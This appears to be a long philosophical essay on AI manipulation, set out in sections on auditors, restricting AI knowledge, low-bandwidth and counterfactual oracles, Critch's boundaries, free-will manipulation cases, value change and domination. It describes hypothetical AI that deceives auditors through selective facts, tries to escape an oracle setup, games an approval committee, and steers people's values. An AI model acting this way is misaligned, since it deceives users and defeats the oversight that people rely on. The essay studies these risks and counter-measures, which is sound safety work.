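Tarsney thinks the idea is useful but not sufficient. People can't question an advertisement or a leaflet, and some won't think to ask. A capable AI might gain so much of their trust that they don't bother to ask, or it might give an answer that misleads them without being clearly false.

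The answers are also difficult to check. If the AI tells a man that a day's research wouldn't change his mind, he will probably skip the research, so nobody will find out whether the answer was right. To deal with this, Evans and colleagues imagine an independent firm of auditors with a public record of judging whether AIs have misled people. A user could then ask the AI whether the auditors would call the last few minutes of conversation misleading. That question has a clear answer if the auditors are consistent. But a superintelligence that could predict the auditors' judgments could also look for the most persuasive selection of facts that they would still approve.

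Auditors also have trouble with claims they can't assess. Evans and colleagues say that evaluators should generally understand important topics at least as well as the AI does, since otherwise they would have to either penalise claims they couldn't verify or assume they were true. Auditors of a superintelligence would often face that choice. On controversial questions, Evans and colleagues would let an AI state almost any view if it expressed enough doubt and described the disagreement. They acknowledge that this may not protect some users from highly skilled deception.

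### Forbidding the AI to model people

The prosecutor's plan depends on knowing how sure the judge must be to convict. If he thinks she needs to be 50 percent sure but she actually needs to be 60 percent sure, his test will never produce a conviction. If he had no idea how sure she needed to be, he would have to choose a more informative test to be safe. Designers might therefore protect people from an AI by keeping it ignorant of how those people think. The AI would then resemble Naïve Bill, who could arrange the cafeteria without knowing what the customers would take.

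Arbital describes an AI of this kind, called a "behaviorist genie" after the psychologists who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. The AI could be extremely good at understanding materials and technology, but its designers would stop it from modelling minds in more detail than they had approved. Two purposes of this limit are to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers and to keep it from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

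Arbital calls this a very severe restriction. The AI could design a turbine, but it couldn't teach anyone how the turbine worked, because teaching requires some idea of what a pupil has misunderstood. It would also have trouble learning what people value, or what they mean by an instruction. If its programmers ask for a safe bridge, it has to know what they would count as unsafe. Arbital considers letting the AI understand some of its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate the programmers. That limit would be hard to set, since an AI that can predict what its programmers will object to has already learned something about how to avoid their objections.

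The restriction would also be hard to enforce. An AI that forecasts electricity use has to predict when people will cook dinner, and one that plans roads has to predict where they will drive. Designers would need a reliable way to detect when the AI was modelling something that people affect, which is nearly everything in a city. Approving each new subject by hand may not be practical, since an AI might propose one every second, as Arbital points out. Paul Christiano commented on the Arbital entry that the idea was so unlikely to become relevant that more urgent problems should come first.

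Keeping the AI ignorant about people wouldn't prevent harm either. Like the recommender with no concept of a political opinion, the AI that designs the bridge could influence people without understanding them. Suppose a committee approves or rejects the AI's plans, and the AI learns from the results. It might discover that the committee approves more plans when the drawings show trees and evening light. It would then produce attractive drawings of weak bridges without knowing that the scenery appeals to the committee.

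An ignorant AI is also less able to be careful. It can't tell that a blunt sentence will devastate a grieving man, or that a woman has misread its warning and is about to take twice the safe dose. An AI can know these things and still be indifferent.

### Narrowing the channel

Designers could limit how much an AI can tell anyone instead of limiting what it knows. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is as intelligent as possible, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible message would get its users to release it. A "low-bandwidth" oracle has to choose from a short list of answers its designers think are safe, such as yes and no.

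Restricting an AI to a few possible answers limits how much it can steer people. An oracle with two possible answers can choose between at most two futures per question, while an AI that can write a page can choose among an astronomical number. The limit weakens as questions add up, because thirty yes-or-no answers allow about a billion combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle be rewarded for each answer separately, so that it gains nothing from a plan that spans several answers.

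They also warn against dividing one question between two oracles. If designers consider five-bit messages safe and let each oracle send one, each can choose from 32 messages, but the pair can produce 1,024 combinations. Some of those might be dangerous even though each half is harmless. Designers can avoid this only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

A short answer can also become true because people act on it, as when investors hear that a company's shares will rise and buy them. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer stays the best once people have heard it. They also suggest ways to make other questions safer. If a funder asks which research project will succeed, the oracle's choice may succeed only because it got the money. To account for this, the funder could also fund a randomly chosen project and reward the oracle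 for how much better its own choice does.

Their other design, the "counterfactual oracle", can give longer answers. Occasionally the system hides an answer from everyone, and a machine later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions:

reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people see it, F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's prediction, and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest estimate. The oracle has no advance information about which answers the system will hide, so it scores best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Influencing the people who do read it doesn't raise its score.

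Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with imaginary companies. If the oracle's prediction is public, a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of what the oracle predicted. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and after people read this the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for predicting the actual profit would predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it would have raised the profit by three quarters.

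The counterfactual oracle's inaccuracy is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will not come true because people act on them. An oracle that predicts a flood on the assumption that nobody will read its forecast gives them time to build a wall. An oracle designed to make predictions that come true might phrase the warning so that nobody acted on it.

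Both designs make an AI much less useful. A machine has to be able to score the counterfactual oracle's hidden answers, so people can't ask the oracle what they ought to care about. Doctors who ask whether a treatment works must be willing to try it even when the system hides the answer, or the oracle won't be rewarded for answering well. The low-bandwidth oracle can handle vaguer questions, because people can reward it for whatever they turn out to like, but it can't explain its answers.

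That is a serious loss for anyone worried about manipulation, because a bare "no" gives people no reasons to weigh. A patient who hears only that she shouldn't have an operation has to trust the oracle or ignore it. A narrow channel prevents the AI from talking her into something with a brilliant argument, but it also leaves her no reasoning to check for mistakes.

Even a one-word answer could change someone's life, for example if a woman asks an oracle whether to leave her husband. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their list to exclude answers that would let the oracle escape, and neither yes nor no would do that. To exclude manipulative answers, the designers would have to know which of the two would manipulate her.

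### A boundary around the person

Some researchers would limit the routes by which an AI can affect people, but not what it may know or say. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch tries to define what separates a living thing from its surroundings. His examples of boundaries elsewhere in the series include a cell membrane, a fence and a national border. He uses a statistical idea called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning more about one side doesn't help you predict the other.

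The crew of a submerged submarine has something like this. They learn about the sea only through their instruments, so if you know the readings and what the crew is already thinking, learning more about the sea won't help you predict what they will do next. They affect the sea only through controls such as the rudder and engines.

Critch divides the whole world into four parts:

- V, the "viscera", which is the inside of the living thing and for a person includes the mind
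- P, the passive boundary, which the surroundings mostly control and which works like perception
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mostly controls and which works like action
- E, the environment, which is everything else

In a perfect boundary, the environment affects the inside only through P, and the inside affects the environment only through A. Critch measures departures from this with two quantities:

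infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the next moment, and Agg combines the values at different moments, for example by averaging them. I stands for conditional mutual information. In the first line, it measures how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the person's next state, for someone who already knows the person's present state and everything the person perceives.

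In a thought experiment, a device hidden under a woman's pillow tosses a coin while she sleeps. Without her perceiving anything, it stimulates her brain so that she decides to vote yes if the coin lands heads and no if it lands tails. An observer who knew everything about her mind and senses could only guess her decision unless they also knew how the coin landed, in which case they could predict it with certainty. The infiltration is one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

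Exfiltration is the reverse case, where information about her mind gets out without passing through her actions, as it would if a machine read her thoughts directly. Forbidding this would protect her privacy, but an AI could still learn a great deal about her from a year of conversation, because what she says counts as action.

This approach avoids having to choose between a person's earlier and later values. The original Bob and the converted Bob want opposite things, but they have the same skin and senses. Critch thinks different parties may agree on boundaries more easily than on preferences, because boundaries rest on general concepts such as information and cause. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, an essay that builds on his work, suggests that people whose mental boundary is intact aren't being manipulated.

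### Speech comes in through the senses

By Critch's measure, speech causes no infiltration, however persuasive it is. If a canvasser talks the woman into voting yes, his words reach her mind through her ears. Once you know what she heard and what she already thought, his plans and motives don't help you predict her decision. The same is true if the canvasser is a superintelligence that compared ten thousand wordings and chose the one that would persuade her. Petrov's porridge doesn't count as infiltration either if his mouth and sense of taste are part of the passive boundary, since he chose to eat what was in front of him.

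In the comments on the essay, one reader asked whether showing someone an advertisement, or offering them a bad trade knowing they would accept, would break their boundary. A reply proposed a different test, in which an influence breaks the boundary if it makes the usual description of how people perceive and act less accurate. Ordinary speech wouldn't break the boundary, but an image or sound far more powerful than those people normally encounter might. The reply conceded that even familiar kinds of advertising are "already pretty bad", and called this a weak point of the whole idea.

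The revised test would catch a hypnotic video, but it might miss a superintelligence acting as a patient adviser. Such a system could say only things a friend might have said, in an ordinary tone, and still get an extraordinary result by choosing what to say and when.

To make up for this, the same reply suggested that autonomous superhuman systems might not be allowed to communicate with people at all. Isolated AIs of about human ability would review every action the systems proposed and reject any that could carry a message. This would block persuasive speech, along with all advice, teaching and warnings. Another reader objected that countries and companies are already using AI systems against one another, so a ban probably isn't realistic. A ban also wouldn't stop all communication, since people who saw an AI silently build a flood wall would learn to expect a flood.

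Suppose that we change the measure so that it counts what people perceive. We would then ask how much the environment and the senses together tell us about a person's next state of mind:

I(V′ ; E, P | V)

This measure counts the canvasser's speech, but it counts teaching even more. A pupil who learns the answers to 100 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions has taken in 100 bits, while a sentence that changes one person's vote might contribute only a few. By this measure, an honest teacher would be more intrusive than a skilled propagandist.

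Measuring information has another flaw, even in the case of the device under the pillow. Suppose the device made the woman vote yes every night instead of tossing a coin. If we considered only worlds where it was switched on, we would learn nothing new from knowing its state. The infiltration would be zero, although she would have no more control over her vote. We could correct this by asking how she would have voted with the device off, but then we would again have to choose a baseline.

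Another commenter doubted that any precise definition of a boundary could work. A narrow boundary would leave easy ways to hurt people without crossing it. If the boundary included a person's entire state, everyone would cross everyone else's all day, and we would have to ask which crossings people accept. The boundary would then add nothing to a theory of implied consent. Someone replied, fairly, that the commenter had asserted this about every possible definition without proving it. But when applied to speech, every definition discussed there is either too narrow or too broad.

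The discussion included a comparison between persuasion and viruses. A virus often enters a cell without tearing the membrane, because the cell lets it in much as it lets in food. To say that the virus violates the cell and the food doesn't, we have to know what each does inside. Similarly, a listener takes in good and bad advice in the same way, so we have to know what the advice does to the listener to tell them apart.

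An AI that respected people's boundaries couldn't use violence against them. It also couldn't drug them in their sleep or stimulate their brains without their knowledge, which a superintelligence might otherwise find easier than conversation. But a strict ban on crossing boundaries could block help that people want. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Davidad, a researcher who hopes to use boundaries in a safety plan, thinks such a plan probably couldn't stop people from dying of cancer, because cancer happens inside a person's boundary.

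Critch allows for some welcome boundary crossings. He describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary if Alex opens up in a way that leaves Bailey's decision-making running, and Bailey then opens up too. For people, this would mean an AI may change someone's mind as long as the change goes through that person's own decision-making.

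Conversation can change how a person makes decisions, though. A woman who has learned from an AI to distrust her sister will decide differently about whom to listen to, and she may then welcome everything else the AI tells her. A student who takes a statistics course also learns a new way of deciding whom to believe. Both changes come through the senses, and each person's later decisions follow from the new way of deciding.

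## Whether values shaped by another mind can be one's own

The woman who has learned to distrust her sister and the student who has taken the statistics course both still make up their own minds, but each uses a new way of deciding that someone else supplied. If only the student's way of deciding is really her own, the reason must be how she acquired it.

Autonomy means governing oneself by values and reasoning that are one's own. If autonomy is the criterion for manipulation, premise 5 of the argument from foreseen influence is false, because an AI can choose how a person changes without manipulating them, as long as they remain autonomous. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence is having the memory, imagination and self-control to act on one's values, and authenticity is having values that are truly one's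 own. A superintelligence could change what someone cares about while leaving their competence intact, or even improving it, so whether it has manipulated them depends mostly on whether their values are still authentic. Some of the hardest cases for authenticity come from the debate about free will, in which philosophers have long imagined manipulators with perfect foresight.

### The goddess and the professor

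Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists think people could still be free and responsible if it were true, for example because people would still respond to reasons and act on desires they endorse. Incompatibilists disagree, and one of their main arguments compares ordinary people with manipulated ones.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can work out which zygote would grow into a man who would cause it. She assembles that zygote, and it becomes Ernie. In *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Torek supposes that the event is the theft of a wallet. At about thirty, Ernie finds the wallet, thinks carefully about what to do, and keeps it. He is mentally healthy, reasons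 well and has excellent self-control. Another man, Bernie, deliberates in the same way and also steals a wallet, but nobody designed him.

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument moves towards ordinary life in steps. In each case, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone called White:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes him selfish enough to decide on murder.
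2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason this way.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish society that trained him to reason this way.
4. Plum came to reason this way in an ordinary deterministic world, without any manipulators.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when scientists press the button, and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary world either.

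De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe the common form of manipulation arguments. One premise is that the manipulated person is neither free nor responsible. The other is that he does not differ from an ordinary person in a deterministic world in any way relevant to freedom or responsibility. If both are true, ordinary people in such a world are neither free nor responsible.

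The manipulation cases matter even though we can judge an AI without knowing whether determinism is true. Matheson (2018) argues in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* that their real threat is that they look like counterexamples to the leading compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Ernie has all the abilities that compatibilists usually require. If his values still aren't his own, we can't tell whether people are autonomous just by checking how well they reason and whether they endorse what they do.

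### Accepting that Ernie is free

Some philosophers hold that Ernie is free and responsible even though Diana planned his theft, a position Michael McKenna calls the hard line. In Harry Frankfurt's particularly strong version, people act freely when they act on desires they want to act on, wherever those desires came from. By this standard, the converted Bob freely chooses conspiracy theories if he is glad he wants them.

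McKenna makes the hard line easier to accept by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the ordinary world. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should also be undecided about Plum after the scientists press the button. McKenna adds that people sometimes change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, as some new parents and religious converts report, and that we still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards.

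John Martin Fischer suggests that our intuitions about these victims are about autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. Ernie could then deserve blame for the theft without being autonomous. This helps with AI, because whether we should blame people for what they do after talking to an AI is separate from whether the AI treated them properly. Petrov's decision could likewise be free even if somebody served him porridge to cause it.

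If Frankfurt is right about autonomy, though, respecting it would restrain a superintelligence very little. The AI could rewrite a person's values completely, and they would be the person's own as long as the rewritten person endorsed them. We might still object to the rewriting, but not because it reduced anyone's autonomy. An autonomy criterion that forbids such rewriting needs what McKenna calls a soft-line reply, which identifies a relevant difference between manipulated people and ordinary ones.

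### Whether a value's history matters

Mele looks for the difference in people's histories. His character Chuck enjoys killing. When he was younger, Chuck had mixed feelings about his cruelty, but he freely worked to get rid of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and replace them with Chuck's. She keeps her memories, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill a neighbour. But the desire fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

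When Sally kills the neighbour, she endorses her desire as fully as Chuck endorses his, so Frankfurt has to treat them alike. Most people would blame Chuck but not Sally. On Mele's historical account, Sally isn't responsible because the psychologists bypassed her capacities to assess her values and decide which to keep.

On John Christman's historical account, a desire is, roughly, someone's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to it, and if nothing was interfering with her ability to reflect. Sally's case fails this test because she would have resisted if she had been awake.

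These accounts apply to good values too. Mele also imagines the psychologists making Chuck as kind as Sally used to be. Chuck then does charitable things that were once unthinkable to him, and many people would give him no credit for them. An AI that made cruel people kind overnight might do a great deal of good, but on a historical account the kindness would not be their own, at least at first.

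Conversation is harder for historical accounts to handle. A superintelligence that talked to Sally for a year could change her values by giving her arguments and stories to think about, and each change would depend on her own judgement. Christman's account does somewhat better than Mele's here, because its test is whether she would have resisted had she understood what was happening. But if the AI could predict which changes she would resist, it could lead her to the same values through a series of changes she wouldn't.

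Someone's judgement can also be bypassed without anyone manipulating them. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sally was. An electromagnetic storm changes her values while she sleeps, and she too kills a neighbour. If Sally's new values aren't her own, neither are Natalie's, but nobody manipulated Natalie.

The reverse happens in Mele's example of Carl, who has promised himself not to snack for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages at him, which give him a mild urge to snack about once a day. Carl can always resist, and gives in about 5 percent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for snacking depends on whether the urge came from a message or arose normally. If Mele is right, Carl still largely governs himself, even though subliminal messages are a textbook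 example of manipulation.

Ernie presents another problem because Diana did all her work before he was born, when he had no values or powers of judgement for her to bypass. On an account like Mele's, his history gives us no more reason to doubt that he is responsible than Bernie's does.

### The most stable cause

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the difference between Ernie and Bernie in the manipulator's relationship to the act. They use causal models, in which an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value without changing its usual causes or the background conditions. X causes Y if some intervention on X would reliably change Y.

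Suppose that X and W both cause an act, Y. On Deery and Nahmias's account, X has a stronger link to Y than W has if it meets two conditions, which Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call reliability and stability:

- Reliability: with the background conditions fixed, the link from X predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the link from W does under interventions on W.
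- Stability: the link from X predicts Y across a wider range of relevant changes to the background conditions than the link from W does.

The causal source of an act is the earlier variable with the strongest link to it. Deery and Nahmias hold that people act with full freedom and responsibility only if that source lies in their own decision-making.

To illustrate stability, they suppose that just after Ernie decides to steal a wallet, his sister messages him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. His decision couldn't allow for a message he didn't know about, but Diana would have foreseen it and designed him differently. In Torek's version, she would have made him turn off his phone earlier in the day. Her decision therefore predicts the theft across more circumstances than Ernie's does, which makes her its source. Nothing in Bernie's distant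 past would have adjusted to the message, so he is the source of his own theft.

For example, suppose a nurse called Noor asks an AI about a job at a remote clinic. Her next week could go in ten ways, depending on things like whether her sister visits and whether she has a bad shift at her current hospital. One AI answers her question accurately. It foresees that she will take the job, but would have given the same answer if it had foreseen that she would refuse. Another AI wants her to take the job, and would change what it said, and when, depending on how her week went.

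| What stays the same | Ways the week could go in which she takes the job |
| --- | --- |
| The accurate AI's answer | 5 of 10 |
| Noor's decision to take the job | 8 of 10 |
| The steering AI's aim | 10 of 10 |

Noor's decision fails to predict the result in two of the ten weeks because something comes up before she can sign the contract. Her decision is still a more stable cause than the accurate AI's answer, so if she consults that AI, she is the source of what she does. If she consults the steering AI, its aim is more stable than her decision. The aim and the decision are about equally reliable, since she would stay at the hospital if either were different. The aim's greater stability therefore makes the AI the source instead of her.

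Both AIs might say the same words to Noor in the week that actually happens, but they differ in what they would have said in the other nine weeks. Armstrong's indifferent AI resembles the accurate one. The approach is close to Turner's test with the shoes, except that it varies the circumstances instead of the shopper's tastes.

This criterion becomes stricter as the AI becomes more capable. If the steering AI could get Noor to take the job in only seven of the ten weeks, she would be the source again. This makes some sense if we want to know who controls her choices, but it is odd if we want to know whether the AI manipulated her, because a less capable AI with the same aim would have tried just as hard.

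### Objections to the criterion

Tierney and Glick argue that reliability and stability can conflict. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because she could have chosen many other methods and times, and each would have changed how the murder happened. The boss's decision is more stable, because he would have hired someone else if she had failed. Neither decision is both more reliable and more stable than the other, so neither person is the source, and it seems to follow that neither is responsible for the murder.

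Deery and Nahmias could say that either reliability or stability is enough. The boss and the assassin would then both be sources. But Ernie would be one too, since his decision is as reliably linked to the theft as Diana's, and there would no longer be a difference between him and Bernie. If only stability counted, a pothole could be the source of a crash, and a driver who wasn't watching the road would not be responsible for it. Tierney and Glick also consider letting people be sources to different degrees, but then Ernie and Bernie would be sources to the same degree.

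The conflict would often arise with AI. If the steering AI only wanted Noor to leave her hospital, it could let her choose the new job, the town and the date. Her decision would then be the more reliable cause of how she left, while the AI's aim would be the more stable cause of her leaving at all.

Torek objects to the assumption that only one agent can be the source of a choice. When several people work together towards a goal, each can be responsible without reducing the responsibility of the others. Noor's choice might similarly be fully hers even if the AI was also fully responsible for it. We would then need another way to explain what she had lost.

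De Marco and Cyr raise a problem about luck by imagining a beginner neurosurgeon who tries to turn a kind woman called Nelida into a killer and succeeds purely by chance. Nelida wakes up with her new values and murders a neighbour. Most of the surgeon's later patients die, and the rest end up with oddities. Almost any small change would have ruined Nelida's operation, so the surgeon's decision is an unstable cause of the murder, and Nelida counts as the source of the murder. Yet her values seem no more her own than Sally's.

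Natalie also counts as the source of what she does, since a storm doesn't adjust to keep its result fixed. So would people whose values an indifferent recommender had changed by accident. Deery and Nahmias's criterion may identify who controls an act, but a person can act on values that aren't her own without anyone else controlling her.

The criterion also seems to count some good teaching as displacement. A tutor who tries one explanation after another until a pupil can solve an equation may be the most stable cause of the pupil solving it, yet hardly anyone would say the tutor had taken away the pupil's autonomy. One could reply that the tutor secures an ability and leaves the pupil to decide how to use it, but that reply relies on more than stability to distinguish teaching from displacement.

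Deery and Nahmias later argued in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that Diana couldn't exist in a universe like ours, even a deterministic one, because information can't travel faster than light. Suppose a civilisation 30 light-years away sends a signal on the day she makes the zygote. When it arrives 30 years later, Ernie stays at home to watch the news instead of finding the wallet. Diana couldn't have known about the signal when she designed him, so to guarantee the theft she would have to watch him and step in whenever he strayed from her plan.

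This is reassuring about anyone who wants to determine the course of a person's life thirty years in advance, but less so about an AI that people talk to every day, because such an AI can adjust as events unfold and doesn't need to foresee everything.

### How parents shape the judge

Parents also shape people from the beginning and adjust as they go. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that parents help create the interests that will make up their child's good. Suppose two parents push their daughter towards music and expect her to thank them one day. If she does, it will be partly because they taught her to love music, so they have formed the values by which she judges them.

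Feinberg saw a similar puzzle about self-determination. To determine her own life, an adult must already have a self. She can't have created that self, because she would have needed an earlier self to do so, and so on without end.

Feinberg's answer was that self-determination develops gradually. Even a small child has a temperament and inclinations of her own, and her parents respond to them. As she grows, she contributes more to what she becomes. At each stage, her new self comes partly from outside influences and partly from an earlier, less fully formed self, so she never has to create herself from nothing. Feinberg also thought that parents should keep important options open until the child is old enough to choose among them.

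This explains why an upbringing can be compatible with self-determination, but it doesn't show that every upbringing is. Ernie also developed gradually, and his earlier selves contributed to his later ones, but Diana chose those contributions too. Ordinary parents usually respond to a temperament they didn't choose and can't fully predict, and it often changes what they hope for their child. A couple who wanted a musician may get their daughter a dog when they find that she prefers animals.

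An AI tutor could respond to the girl's love of animals in the same way. Or it could use that love to make her a musician, perhaps by telling her that dogs enjoy the violin. The tutor attends closely to who she is in both cases, but only in the first does it let her inclinations affect what she becomes. To apply Feinberg's answer to a superintelligence, we would have to ask whether the girl's inclinations can change the AI's plans for her or only its methods.

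According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if the scientists only programmed him at the start of his life, but not if they manipulate him directly later, because the process that produces his decision is then not his own. Fischer's distinction fits the idea that a child has no earlier values to override. But it would be a poor guide to what an AI may do, because the earlier the AI started shaping a person, the less impaired that person's autonomy would seem. Fischer is judging whether Plum is responsible, and a designer can wrong a child who grows up to be a responsible adult.

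### Directing a change while it happens

An adult can take part in changing her own values in a way that a baby can't. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, bases her account of value change on this difference. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI must not change people's values illegitimately or prevent them from changing their values legitimately. In her account, legitimacy depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new values are good, because the change also alters the standards by which the person would judge those values.

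Ammann's main examples are three people who come to love jazz, including Daniel and Elsa. Daniel dozes through a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members appreciate the music. She thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, because Daniel directed the process himself and could have stopped or changed course at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

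The third person, Finley, had no opinion of jazz until a recommender system began showing them videos about it. Within a few weeks, Finley was obsessed. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the system served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. Still, Finley could have stopped more easily than Elsa. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She concedes that self-determination doesn't fully explain legitimacy, and wants to test her account on parenting and education. Young children can do little to redirect their upbringing, so the account will probably have to change to cover those cases.

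One reader suggested that people might welcome some changes they couldn't interrupt, much as someone crossing a hanging bridge might be safer if they couldn't stop in the middle. Ammann saw the appeal and accepted that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that would magically make everyone peaceful. But she would rather lose those changes than risk much worse outcomes by giving up on legitimacy.

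Another reader described people being paid $1 million to take a pill that makes them 1 percent more like a mass murderer. They could stop at any time, but each pill makes them more willing to take the next. Ammann's account therefore has the same weakness as continuing consent, because a superintelligence could leave Daniel free to stop while choosing for him a path on which he never wants to.

Ammann thinks AI could take control of people's values without any such plan. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she writes that a system can improve its predictions of what people want either by learning more from past data or by changing people to fit its predictions. An AI assistant guessing what its user wants for dinner might do better if the user always asked for a burger and fries. It could gradually discourage them from trying new dishes, and their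 tastes would become poorer as well as easier to predict.

A reader replied that systems that influence people don't necessarily make them more predictable. Clickbait maximises the chance of a click now but may make someone harder to predict later, and a system might gain more by keeping a person's values constantly changing. Ammann agreed that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from how companies use prediction to make money.

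### Changes that people don't notice

Finley knows about the jazz, but Buijsman and colleagues worry about changes that people don't notice, which they call inauthentic value shifts. They suggest that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person is able to become aware of it. Without that awareness, the person can't judge whether the change fits their practical identity, the central commitments that shape how they see the world and act.

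In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Those who used the assistant were more likely to express the view it favoured, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 percent when it contradicted it. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kind of errors when they no longer had its help.

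These two studies show that people can absorb a bias without noticing, but they tested only an opinion and a classification task over a short period. Buijsman and colleagues infer that repeated use of AI could change what people value in the long run, which neither study tested. They think such changes would be harder to repair than a loss of skill, because people may recover a lost skill by working without the AI but may not want their old values back.

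Even a requirement as modest as awareness may be too strict if people have to notice each change in their values as it happens. People who move to a new city or join a new group of friends often take on some of the values around them without noticing, and we don't usually conclude that their new values belong to somebody else. Buijsman and colleagues require only that people be able to become aware of a change, which most of those who moved could do by talking to an old friend. But a superintelligence could change people's values too gradually for even the old friend to notice.

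*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) reports two criticisms of this account by Aboodi (2025). The first is that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem if they result from manipulation, but are not a problem separate from manipulation. The second is that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised and rich societies. The paper replies that designers of AI need to address alienation from one's own identity, and that this is a special concern for people in other cultures because language models tend to reflect American values.

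Natalie's story supports them on the first point. She lost her kindness because of a storm, and that seems bad for her even though nobody manipulated her. But if a storm can make someone's values inauthentic, inauthenticity alone can't distinguish manipulation from other influence. If Aboodi is right instead, we have to identify manipulation before we can tell which value shifts matter. Either way, we can't define manipulation in terms of authenticity, though authenticity may be something that manipulation often damages.

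Aboodi's second criticism is harder to assess. People who care more about family or tradition than about individual self-government might not mind that their values came from others, and might even prefer it. They could still object if an AI replaced their community's values with a foreign company's, but they would be objecting to where the new values came from rather than to not having chosen them.

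Designers could build an AI that meets both Ammann's condition and that of Buijsman and colleagues. It could keep a record of how Noor's stated values had changed since she began using it, show her the record whenever she asked, and help her reverse any change she regretted. She would be aware of the changes and able to correct them, but only as long as the AI kept the record honestly and continued to help.

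## Power over people that is held but not used

Noor can see and correct the changes in her values only because the AI lets her. Some philosophers think this alone makes her unfree, even if the AI never stops helping.

These philosophers belong to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit, its leading living defender, told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, having a master was what made a person unfree. The standard example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. Republicans say this slave is unfree because his master could start whipping him tomorrow for any reason or none. He would be largely free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you.

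On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. The slave's life improves, but it would be odd to say that he is becoming free. Similarly, a person who learned to avoid the subjects that prompted an AI to steer her would be coping with its power without reducing it.

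If freedom from domination is the criterion, premise 5 of the argument from foreseen influence is false, because an AI may pick how people change as long as they can hold it to account. But domination differs from manipulation. A teenager who nags for a phone manipulates a parent who has far more power, and a slave owner may give his slaves nothing but honest advice. The two wrongs do seem related. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz as saying that coercion and manipulation both subject one person's will to another's.

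### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since looked for ways to make a superintelligence care about people. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree even if these researchers succeeded. Like a pet that is free to roam the house, they could do as they liked only for as long as the superintelligence allowed.

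If Sparrow is right, an AI could treat Noor perfectly in every conversation and still leave her unfree. The transcripts would not show this, because two AIs might say the same things to her even if she could replace one of them tomorrow and nobody could stop the other, whatever it did.

Unused power can also change how people behave. Sparrow expects that people would try to please a superintelligence, as dogs and cats try to please us, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about its reaction. Suppose a town's AI has never punished anyone for criticising it, but could close any resident's bank account. Many residents might still keep their criticisms to themselves.

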